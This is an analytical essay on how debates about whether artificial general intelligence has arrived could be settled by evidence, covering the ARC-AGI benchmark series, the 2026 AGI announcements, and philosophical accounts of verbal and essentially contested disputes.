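When systems pass a benchmark, its makers often replace it. ARC Prize says its benchmark series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under that definition, passing one benchmark can't prove that a system is AGI, because the benchmark samples only a few skills.

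Benchmarks are replaced quickly. In March 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* described its benchmark as the only unsaturated one for general agentic intelligence. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December a model had scored 100 percent with its maker's harness, though only 70.3 percent with the standard one. The ARC Prize Foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

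Chollet gave the ARC-AGI series a stopping point in December 2024, when o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1. He wrote that people will know AGI has arrived when they can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This answers the possible objection that no machine could ever close the gap if it is defined as whatever machines still can't do, though Chollet didn't specify who has to try to create such tasks or for how long. His criterion also requires that ordinary people find a new benchmark's tasks easy. If they can't do the invention tasks in ARC-AGI-4 either, a machine's failure at them won't reveal a gap between machines and people.

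The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a way to distinguish an honest revision from an excuse. He observed that when a prediction fails, scientists usually keep the core of the theory and change a supporting assumption. He thought this was reasonable as long as the change led to a new prediction that turned out to be true. When Uranus deviated from the orbit predicted by Newton's laws, astronomers proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain a deviation in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Lakatos called the first kind of change progressive and the second degenerating.

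If a machine passes a test of how efficiently it learns new skills, someone who claims that machines learn less efficiently than people can blame the test. But she should then predict that the machine will fail new tasks that require the same ability and that people can manage. A prediction like this proved correct in 2025, when o3 did far worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, while people still solved most of the grids. Replacing the first test with the second was therefore a legitimate revision, and later models that do well on both have closed the gap that ARC-AGI-2 revealed.

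ARC Prize next predicted that people would stay more efficient than machines on ARC-AGI-3. That prediction failed within six months, when GPT-6 Astra came out. Someone who still thinks machines learn less efficiently than people could suggest that Astra had trained on similar games. That would be a progressive move if she also predicted that Astra would do much worse on games of a different kind, and this was then found to be true. Without such a prediction, she would be moving the goalposts.

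People who announce AGI can also change the criterion after seeing the result. They do this if they cite a benchmark score as proof, then learn that the system can't do an ordinary office job and reply that AGI never required that.

Lakatos thought we can't always tell the two kinds of revision apart immediately, since a prediction may take years to test. A test-maker can make this easier by making commitments before anyone takes the test. For ARC-AGI-4, she could publish the score and conditions required to pass and state what a pass would show, such as "this system can invent methods as well as the median adult". She could name the only grounds on which she would withdraw that verdict, such as a leak of the tasks or a drop of more than 20 points on a sealed reserve set. She could also predict how well passing systems will do at some work outside the test, so that a wrong prediction would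 count against the benchmark.

Finally, she should commit to saying which earlier passes the successor test, ARC-AGI-5, overturns and why, if it corrects a defect in the old test. If it measures a different ability, the earlier passes stand, and the new test adds a criterion.

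## What keeps the arguments about near-term general intelligence from being settled by evidence?

People who argue about how soon AGI will arrive seldom say in advance what a given result would show, as the designer of a test can. Their arguments mix testable claims with choices about what "AGI" means and guesses about what the technology can become. Events since 2025 have settled several of the testable claims, some against the sceptics and some against the optimists.

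### The sceptical argument

Most arguments that AGI is not near rest on three premises:

1. A system must have ability C to be an AGI.
2. Current systems lack C.
3. Scaling, which means training similar systems with more data and computing power, will not supply C.

Premise 1 is a matter of definition. Someone who leaves C out of her definition makes no factual mistake, though her definition may be poor. Premise 2 is empirical once somebody specifies a test for C. Premise 3 is a conjecture about how these systems work and what limits them, which nobody understands well.

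Sceptics disagree about what C is. Three candidates come up often.

| Ability C | Evidence that systems lack it | Why scaling would not supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from little data | Programs need far more practice than people to master a game | Data and electricity will run out before scale makes up the difference |
| Learning on the job | Companies train models separately to use browsers, spreadsheets and other software | Most jobs consist of small, local tasks that nobody can train for in advance |
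| Originating ideas | Models do worse when a question differs from the textbook | The systems lack algorithms that evolution took a very long time to find |

Even if all three premises are true, AGI could still be near, because developers can do other things besides scaling. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after investments of about half a trillion dollars. But five months earlier, OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, whose training included reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. To conclude that AGI is not near, a sceptic has to claim that nothing developers are likely to try before some date will supply C, which is much harder to defend than a claim about scaling alone.

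The usual evidence on data efficiency also depends on when one starts counting experience. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached the top rank after studying human games and then, by one estimate, playing against versions of itself for 60,000 years. Someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed roughly 2,600 times as much. But a person new to StarCraft already knows what maps, armies and shortages are. A language model also brings earlier learning to a new game, and GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than people in ARC-AGI-3.

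So premise 2 may well be true if one counts everything a model has been trained on, but it is false for these games if one counts from the first move. Both can be measured, at least roughly, and which one matters for general intelligence is part of premise 1. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, counts the training. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less than they have, a standard that no human meets either.

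### Learning on the job and having ideas

Developers pay for practice environments in which models learn to navigate a browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn such things by themselves at work, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objects that someone would have to train it for the way her lab prepares slides, then train it again for the next small task, while a human assistant would learn from a few corrections.

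The dilemma is less convincing than the example. A company that sells a model today has a reason to teach it Excel now, even if it expects a much better learner in two years. Teaching a skill once is also more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common software, but points out that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace. To check whether a model can acquire such knowledge, a tester could give it a lab's slides and a technician's corrections, then count how many corrections it needs.

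A little evidence on this comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company had painstakingly written instructions to show its models how things are done there, and that some of these instructions now make Astra's work worse. This suggests newer models need less preparation for a particular workplace, but Brockman has a product to sell, and his remark doesn't show that Astra learned the company's ways from experience.

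The third candidate for C is the hardest to test. In the 2025 dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues to another researcher, Abram, that general intelligence requires the ability to arrive at ideas without copying them. He thinks children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it, whereas language models take the concept from human text. He concludes that a mind of this kind probably needs several algorithmic ideas. He sees no strong evidence that researchers have found most of them, so he argues for spreading the probability of AGI over a long period.

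Abram points out that steel doesn't arrange itself into bridges either, but that was no reason to think bridges were far off once people were trying to build them. Abram also sees people's ability to talk to a computer as evidence that many of the ideas are already in place. Tsvi answers that when a machine does something surprising, we should conclude partly that it is more intelligent than we thought and partly that the task required less intelligence.

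This principle is sensible, and the history of computer chess supports it. But it doesn't specify how to divide the credit for a success between the machine and the task, so a sceptic can explain away any success by saying that the task didn't require the missing ability. She can avoid this by naming a task that she thinks does require it before a machine has done that task. Abram asks for this, and suggests a benchmark of analogies. Abram worries that people will otherwise treat whatever machines haven't done yet as fundamental.

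Abram gives an example of evidence changing a view about mechanism. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on about as much text as a person learns language from. Some of these models reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Abram had thought that this kind of network could not represent human concepts well enough to learn so much from so little text, and gave up that view. Tsvi was unimpressed because GPT-2 is a weak model. Both might accept the result as important if a model reached GPT-4's level from, say, ten times the text a well-read person reads in a lifetime, and researchers could run that experiment without agreeing on what AGI means.

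### Trends and engineering

The simplest argument for near-term AGI extrapolates from past progress. Abram starts with a version in which GPT-1 wrote like a primary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-3 like a high-school student in 2020, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in every subject in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. If the trend continues, models will soon surpass the best people in every field.

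Tsvi replied that models learn from human text, so progress could stop somewhere in the human range. Abram accepted that this defeats the argument as stated and gave a better one, based on changes in how developers train models. When people rate a model's answers, the model is limited by what people can recognise as good rather than by what they can write. When a program checks the answers, as with many problems in mathematics and coding, a model can go well beyond what people can do. This argument also relies on a conjecture about mechanism, that skill at checkable problems carries over to work that no program can check.

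A trend can also look different depending on the starting point. GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025 because it was only slightly better than OpenAI's previous best models. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, a reply to an editorial by Marcus, accurately described the improvement over the original GPT-4 as very large and in line with the trend.

Benchmark scores also don't always rise smoothly. On ARC-AGI-3, with the standard harness, three successive OpenAI models scored 0.43, 7.8 and 62.7 percent in 2026. Extending a straight line through the first two scores would have given about 15 percent for the third. ARC Prize's *Results* show a similar gap between models available at the same time. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3, where the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above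 97 percent. ARC Prize describes the pattern as almost binary, because once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. When scores jump like this, a low score is weak evidence that progress will be slow, and a rapid rise on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict results on the next.

Even a steady trend can't tell us when general intelligence will arrive unless we know how much further there is to go. Abram discusses a graph whose line rises from "preschooler" to "automated AI researcher". Abram finds the projection intuitively plausible but asks how anyone decided where to put the labels.

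A second optimistic argument is that the remaining gaps are a matter of engineering. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (April 2026), Brockman said that the debate about how far text models could go was over and that they would lead to AGI. By September he was saying that whether a system stores memories in its weights or in a scratchpad is a detail. Abram similarly argues that developers can fix weaknesses one after another, and that when an attempt fails they only have to try again.

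This is premise 3 in reverse, and it is just as much a conjecture. Tsvi compares the belief that deep learning will lead to AGI with the belief that AGI will be a computer program, which is true and informative but leaves almost everything about the program open. "Engineering" is also so vague that people can say a gap only needed engineering if it closes and needs more engineering if it doesn't. To make a prediction, an optimist has to name the gap, the date by which it will close and how much developers may change along the way.

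Some optimists reply that current systems don't need the missing ability themselves, because they will help researchers find out how to build it. Patel compares this to a shop that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. He finds it implausible that an automated researcher that can't learn the way a child does would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. Tsvi accepts that AI could speed up the relevant research, but doubts that it will more than double the speed. One could try to measure the speedup if the two sides agreed which research is relevant, but Tsvi doesn't think most of what OpenAI does qualifies.

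### The case that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four professors at the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson, who wrote about the essay for the university, they begin by rejecting conditions that people don't meet, such as making no errors or being able to do every cognitive task. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a capable body, since Stephen Hawking could hardly move, and that a general intelligence doesn't have to work like a human mind or surpass it.

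The professors then apply the kind of evidence that people use to judge one another, in three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Did models meet it, in their view? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy, adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert level | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required, since hardly any human meets it |

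For the first tier, they could point to a 2025 experiment at their own university in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, a higher rate than for the actual humans.

Rejecting conditions that no human meets is a reasonable choice of definition, but the three tiers depend on an empirical assumption that evidence sufficient for a person is also sufficient for a machine. If a stranger wins an olympiad medal, we don't check whether she can remember yesterday's conversation, because in people the first ability almost always comes with the second. Language models can have the first without the second. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage. The same medal is therefore weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's.

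Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a related objection in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They describe pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they hadn't seen before, though nobody would credit them with flexible reasoning on that basis. They also cite an experiment in which language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but by different criteria. When the evidence was limited, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. Such differences matter because they can help researchers predict where a system will fail next.

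Their other objection, that the San Diego professors have changed the original meaning of AGI, is less convincing. Gubrud's 1997 definition compared machines with the human brain in complexity and speed. It included neither robustness nor transfer to new situations, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat as the original standard. Legg and Hutter, whom they also cite, defined intelligence but set no threshold for AGI. Some of their economic evidence is also old. They rely on studies from 2023 to show that the best systems could do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job.

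### Failed predictions and what people did next

In late 2025 some sceptics argued that language models had been trained on most of what people have written and had answered billions of questions, yet had never produced a correct and original idea in any field. That argument is now out of date, since AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Axios reported that Astra had helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers.

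Abram's complaint in the 2025 dialogue has held up no better. Abram found that models' attempts to prove new theorems usually contained a basic logical error, which newer versions only made harder to spot. Checking a proof by computer exposes errors of that kind.

Before these results, sceptics Quattrociocchi and colleagues had written that proofs of some problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős did not change their assessment, because the models had mostly searched for and recombined existing techniques, and because some of the problems had stayed open since few people had worked on them. The second reason can't apply to Navier–Stokes, one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The first reason might, and mathematicians could check by identifying which steps in the proof have no precedent. They would have to judge human proofs by the same standard, since most of those also combine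 known techniques.

Low benchmark scores have also quickly become outdated as evidence. In April 2025, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* compared that score with the human average of 60 percent. The leading models have since far exceeded that average. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the model's 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 scandalous. Two months later, Astra nearly completed the benchmark with OpenAI's adapter.

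A reader commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge dismissed such a result in advance, saying that even 100 percent would be irrelevant because developers would get there by training on large numbers of similar games. This view is consistent, since training for a test makes success less informative than failure. But someone who holds it can't offer the benchmark as a way to prove her wrong. She needs another test that developers can't prepare for, and should say what score on it would change her mind.

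Optimists have missed dates as well. In March 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Few people would say that this happened, though "smarter" is vague enough to argue about. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more definite forecast in March 2025, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. When that period ended, Amodei said that this was true within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Readers then disagreed about whether the forecast had been about Anthropic's code or everyone's. It was false if it meant everyone's, and specifying whose code it covered would have prevented the dispute.

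Patel writes that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that such work requires more than he had realised. He predicts that by 2030 models will be significantly better at continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but won't have automated all knowledge work. He expects to revise his view again then and look for the next missing ability.

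Patel defines AGI as a system that can completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He revises his theory about which abilities that takes, but he keeps the definition. The definition would be a usable criterion if it also specified how to count jobs. It does commit him to accepting a system that automates the work by means he considers crude, even if it never learns the way a person does.

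### The announcements of September 2026

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, Brockman told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether the model qualified. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

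Brockman told Stratechery that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. Researchers could test this prediction, taken literally, by asking a sample of people to write down their thresholds and having independent judges compare the models with each one. Without such a survey, nobody can tell whether he was right, because he didn't say what most people's threshold is.

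Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was more definite, writing three days after the launch that "AGI has arrived." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February and that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. This financial interest is a reason to ask Huang for evidence, but it doesn't make his statement false.

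Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, recalls that in March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. It would have been useful to know whether Astra met that threshold, but his September post did not mention it. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he had also called the AGI milestone senseless on a recent earnings call.

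Marcus answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, agrees that Huang's claim was more like marketing than measurement, but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped develop the definition based on a well-educated adult, then turned to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence.

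The accusation is partly fair. Marcus did not invent the tasks in response to Astra, since the bet dates from 2024. But few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, so a system could meet the standard of a well-educated adult and still fail the tasks. Someone who uses both standards should say which one he is applying and what he would conclude if a system met only that one.

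Published accounts disagree on whether Brockman used a definition of AGI. The Next Web wrote that he used the one in OpenAI's charter, which it described as systems generally smarter than humans, but the charter refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold.

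On 10 September the society therefore compared Astra with tests that other people had proposed. Its list goes back to Turing's imitation game and includes the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by producing something its designers can't explain from its design. It also includes the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and the employment test, which requires machines to do the jobs people are paid for. The society relied on results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game. It notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

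OpenAI reported uneven scores for Astra: 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. The comparison shows where evidence exists and where it is missing. It could not produce a verdict, because there is no agreement on which of these tests a system must pass or how to weigh a near-perfect score in mathematics against a failure to make coffee.

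ARC Prize, whose benchmark provided some of the most striking evidence, also declined to call Astra AGI. It had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI.

### Revenue and interest rates

Some people hope to avoid these problems by looking at the economy. Patel argues that if models were like human workers on a server, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. Patel rejects the common reply that new technology takes a long time to spread. Companies hire people all the time, Patel argues, and a model would be easier to take on than a new employee and could read all of a company's documents in minutes.

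This is a better test of whether models can replace workers at current prices and with current safeguards than of intelligence. The San Diego professors regard profitability as a possible result of general intelligence rather than part of it, and a company may have to keep a human in a job for legal reasons no matter how capable the machine is.

The economist Basil Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. As Roytburg explains his reasoning, real rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of economic growth people expect. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have talked about growth of 5 or 10 percent or more. If investors believed the higher figure, real rates should be near 10 percent, and they were not.

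Real rates had risen by three to four points since 2021, but from an unusually low level, and central banks had raised rates in the meantime to fight inflation. The measure is precise and hard for any one company to manipulate, but it reflects what investors expect, and they may be wrong. They might also expect AGI but think it will raise growth only slightly.

### Are these arguments philosophical?

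Some parts of the dispute are philosophical, and no evidence could settle them. No experiment can establish that a general intelligence must learn from little data, or that a system which keeps its lessons in a file hasn't really learned. Brockman considers the storage mechanism a detail, while others consider it essential, and they could agree about every future test result and still disagree about this.

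Some views about whether AGI has arrived are equally unaffected by new results. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks we got AGI when models learned to use language, because they could then attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He and Peter Norvig announced its arrival in 2023. He treats generality as separate from level of ability, so he considers an early language model general even though it was barely articulate, and a pocket calculator narrow even though it is superhuman. Astra's scores can't confirm or refute this view, because he would have counted much weaker models as AGI. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, has used Astra and finds that it saves him time but lacks a creative spark. Further scores won't affect his view either until he names something that a system with the spark could do and Astra can't.

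Evidence can settle claims that include a task, a threshold and a date. Events refuted the forecast that people would stay more efficient than machines on ARC-AGI-3, and the broad version of Amodei's forecast about code. Neither refutation required philosophical argument. Patel's prediction about revenue in 2030 will be just as easy to check.

Conjectures about mechanism fall in between. Nobody can look inside a model and count the missing algorithms, but rival conjectures assign different probabilities to future events, so those events can favour one conjecture over another. In the dialogue, Abram put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60 percent, while Tsvi gave the AI companies' current research less than a 4 percent chance of producing it by then. Suppose someone finds the two views equally credible and treats these figures as each view's probability of AGI by 2030.

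| By 2030 | Probability that Abram's view is right | Probability that Tsvi's view is right |
|---|---|---|
| AGI has arrived | 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.04) = 94% | 6% |
| AGI has not arrived | 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.96) = 29% | 71% |

Either outcome should change her mind, though arrival would change it more. The calculation also requires Abram and Tsvi to mean the same event. Abram uses "AGI" for today's fairly general systems and "superintelligence" for what is at issue, AI that can do almost anything better than people can. Tsvi's earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, defines AGI as something that has very large effects on the world in the way humanity does, by working out how to work things out and then using the results to build powerful things. A system that took over most of the world's scientific research would probably meet both definitions, but one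 that proved great theorems and changed little else might meet neither, which would leave the disagreement unresolved in 2031.

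## Is the disagreement about facts, words or values?

Suppose that in 2031 Abram and Tsvi agree about everything AI systems can do but still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. They may just be using the word differently. The philosopher David Chalmers borrows an example from William James in *Verbal Disputes*. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if that means being north of it, then east, south and west. He doesn't if it means being in front of it, then beside it, behind it and on its other side, because the squirrel always faces him. People who accept this distinction have nothing left to argue about.

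### Banning the word

Chalmers tests whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and its synonyms, then checking whether any part of the original disagreement remains. If nothing remains, the dispute was only about the word. The test can fail for very basic words, such as "good" in a language with no other moral terms, because the ban leaves people unable to state a real disagreement. "AGI" doesn't have this problem because people usually explain it in other words.

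Suppose Ana and Ben both expect next year's best model to prove difficult theorems, master most new games as quickly as people do, and lose track of a month-long project unless it keeps notes. Ana thinks this model will be an AGI and Ben thinks it won't. The ban also covers the terms "general intelligence" and "human-level".

| What they still disagree about | What the dispute was about |
|---|---|
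| Nothing | The word |
| Whether the model reasons or, like Block's machine, only looks up replies | Facts about how the model works |
| Whether a company should need a licence to sell it | Values, and perhaps facts about the risks |

So two people can predict exactly the same behaviour and still have more than a verbal dispute.

When the two sides offer rival definitions, Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own name. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) recounts an argument from December 2025 where this helps. Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper, argued that human intelligence isn't general, and Demis Hassabis replied that brains are "extremely general". We could call a mind general₁ if it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and general₂ if it can handle most possible problems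 with the time and memory it actually has.

Hassabis claimed that people are general₁, while Goldfeder and colleagues mainly argue that people aren't general₂. Both claims can be true. Goldfeder and colleagues also doubt that people are general₁, so a factual disagreement remains about what brains could do with unlimited resources. Benchmark scores provide no evidence about that.

A dispute about a word can still be worth having. Chalmers points out that what counts as murder or marriage makes a serious difference to people's lives, and that words such as "terrorism" affect how people feel about whatever they describe. "AGI" had legal consequences for Microsoft and OpenAI until 2026, and it still influences investors and governments. If Ana and Ben are arguing about how a law should use the word, they need to discuss the consequences of each use, because more facts about the model's abilities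 won't settle the argument.

### An essentially contested concept?

Distinguishing the meanings of a word doesn't always end the argument. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, observed that people who discover they use "art" or "democracy" differently often keep insisting that their own use is the proper one. He thought they could have good reasons for this, even though no argument could settle the matter.

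He imagined a championship in a game like skittles that has no points and no judges. The champions are the team that plays best. One team relies on speed and another on accuracy, and each team's supporters believe theirs is the best way to play. They can all defend their view, but no general principle determines how much speed is worth relative to accuracy.

Gallie set out seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. "General intelligence" clearly meets some of them.

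| Condition | Does "general intelligence" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The concept stands for a valued achievement | Usually, though some psychologists use it only for a pattern in test scores |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, such as learning, memory and reasoning |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes |
| New circumstances can change what counts, in ways nobody can predict | Yes |
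| Each side knows that others use the concept differently, and defends its own use against theirs | Among many researchers, but less often elsewhere |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example | Doubtful |
| Competition between the uses helps to preserve or develop what was valuable in the example | Unclear |

The fourth condition fits the history of AI well. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, people raise the standard each time a machine meets it. The fifth is less secure, because people who don't know that others use the word differently can't be defending their own use against theirs. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) complain that most references to AGI treat its meaning as settled and so create an "illusion of consensus".

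The human mind is the obvious original example. Hendrycks and colleagues take it as their model, but Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that didn't depend on people, and Goldfeder and colleagues consider people too specialised to serve as the example. On the last condition, doubts about what the first ARC benchmark measured did lead to better tests. Gallie warned, however, that competition over a concept can do more harm than good.

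Aguilera Briones thinks that intelligence has several of Gallie's properties but leaves open whether the rival sides share an example. This matters because Gallie needed his last two conditions to tell a contested concept from a confused one. If one team is playing for speed and another for accuracy, they are not competing for the same title, and separate titles would end the dispute. Likewise, a regulator who wants early warning of danger and a psychologist who compares minds may not be rivals, and could use two different words.

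Even so, some of the disagreement is clearly about values. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) finds that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions. For example, OpenAI's charter counts only "economically valuable work". If that means paid work, a machine could meet the definition and still be no help to a parent raising a child at home. Whether that is a flaw in the definition depends on what one thinks such machines are for.

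### Scoring the definitions

If evidence about AI can't determine which definition is right, one can still ask which definitions would let independent judges reach a verdict. Aguilera Briones's framework, DAF-AGI, rates definitions as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- Test: the definition provides a procedure that a system could fail.
- Breadth: it fixes a wide range of abilities in advance, or requires success on tasks the system wasn't prepared for.
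- Autonomy: it states whether the system has to set its own goals. Either answer earns a high rating, and silence earns a low one.
- Standard: it specifies whom or what the system has to match.
- Stability: results from different years remain comparable.

He doesn't combine the ratings into a total, because that would hide where the definitions differ. He also records, but doesn't rate, who wrote each definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who can change the rules.

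The table shows his ratings and why the definitions led to different verdicts on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks.

| Kind of definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability | Is the claim correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people on cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
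| Does most economically valuable work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided, for lack of evidence about jobs |
| Reaches a level of performance and breadth | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, the systems were at the "emerging" level |
| Matches a well-educated adult on ten abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
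| Learns new skills efficiently | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, the best 2025 contest entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles |
| No shared definition is possible or desirable | Low | – | – | – | – | Rejects the question |

"Well-educated adult" can set two standards. A system could beat such an adult on many selected tasks, or it could match her on every major ability. The evidence given is for the first, but the claim sounds convincing partly because readers can take it to mean the second.

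Its defenders can reply that the stricter definitions require too much, and that a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do shouldn't also need the same kind of memory. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument for choosing one definition over another. He asks only that people make it openly and disclose what they stand to gain. Testing the system again can't settle the argument, because it is about what the definition is for.

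The ratings are less certain than they appear in the table. Aguilera Briones devised the criteria, chose the definitions and did all the scoring. He also wrote the first definition by combining common phrases, so its low ratings partly reflect his wording. He gave the ten-ability definition a high rating for its test, although Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to give different scores. Another rater could easily have rated the test partial. Aguilera Briones has published his rules and reasons, so others can repeat the exercise.

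Some of the evidence, which dates from 2024 and 2025, is now outdated. The leading models have since scored over 93 percent on ARC-AGI-2, though not in the contest, so the reason for one of the negative verdicts no longer holds. A high score on that benchmark doesn't prove that a system learns every kind of skill efficiently, but the change shows that facts about AI can change the verdict under a fixed definition.

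### Dropping or replacing the term

Some critics would rather give up the concept of general intelligence. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued for this in October 2025 at the meeting announced in the Royal Society's *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Turing Test* (2025). She compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off. Chemists abandoned phlogiston when they found that burning things combine with oxygen. Vallor thinks a richer account of separate capabilities can likewise explain everything "general intelligence" was supposed to explain. In an abstract for a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, she proposes asking instead which capabilities people and the planet need to flourish but don't already have.

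4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) accepts much of this as a point about science but compares AGI to a word processor. No scientific theory contains a faculty of word processing, yet everybody knows what a word processor is, and word processors transformed office work. AGI could likewise be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks well enough for people to use it instead of hiring someone. This is a good reply to the phlogiston comparison, since a product doesn't have to explain anything. But it doesn't make AGI easy to test, because somebody still has to decide how many tasks are enough.

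Vallor's alternative is easier to test in one respect, because separate capabilities, such as remembering a conversation for a week, are easier to specify than general intelligence. But her question about which capabilities people need is harder to answer, because it requires agreement about what it means to flourish.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues don't want "AGI" to be the main goal of AI research. They argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus, encourages vague hypotheses, makes value judgements look purely technical and lets incentives or luck determine what researchers pursue. It also postpones decisions about what a tool is for and excludes affected communities and other disciplines from those decisions. They recommend more specific and varied goals, with more people involved in choosing them.

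They admit they can't rule out the objection that researchers could simply define AGI better. But they argue that people often value the term because it offers the whole field a single goal, which conflicts with having many goals. They also expect the associations of "intelligence" and "generality" to keep feeding hype however carefully researchers define them.

Specific goals are much easier to test. A goal such as "find at least as many tumours in these 1,000 scans as the median radiologist, with no more false alarms" leaves little to argue about. However, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues suggest that if the field needs one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That may be a better goal than AGI, but it is even harder to turn into a test.

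Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system qualifies if it can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure this by how quickly the system learns new tasks. They see no reason for one system to be best at everything, and think that an AI that predicts protein structures shouldn't also have to do laundry.

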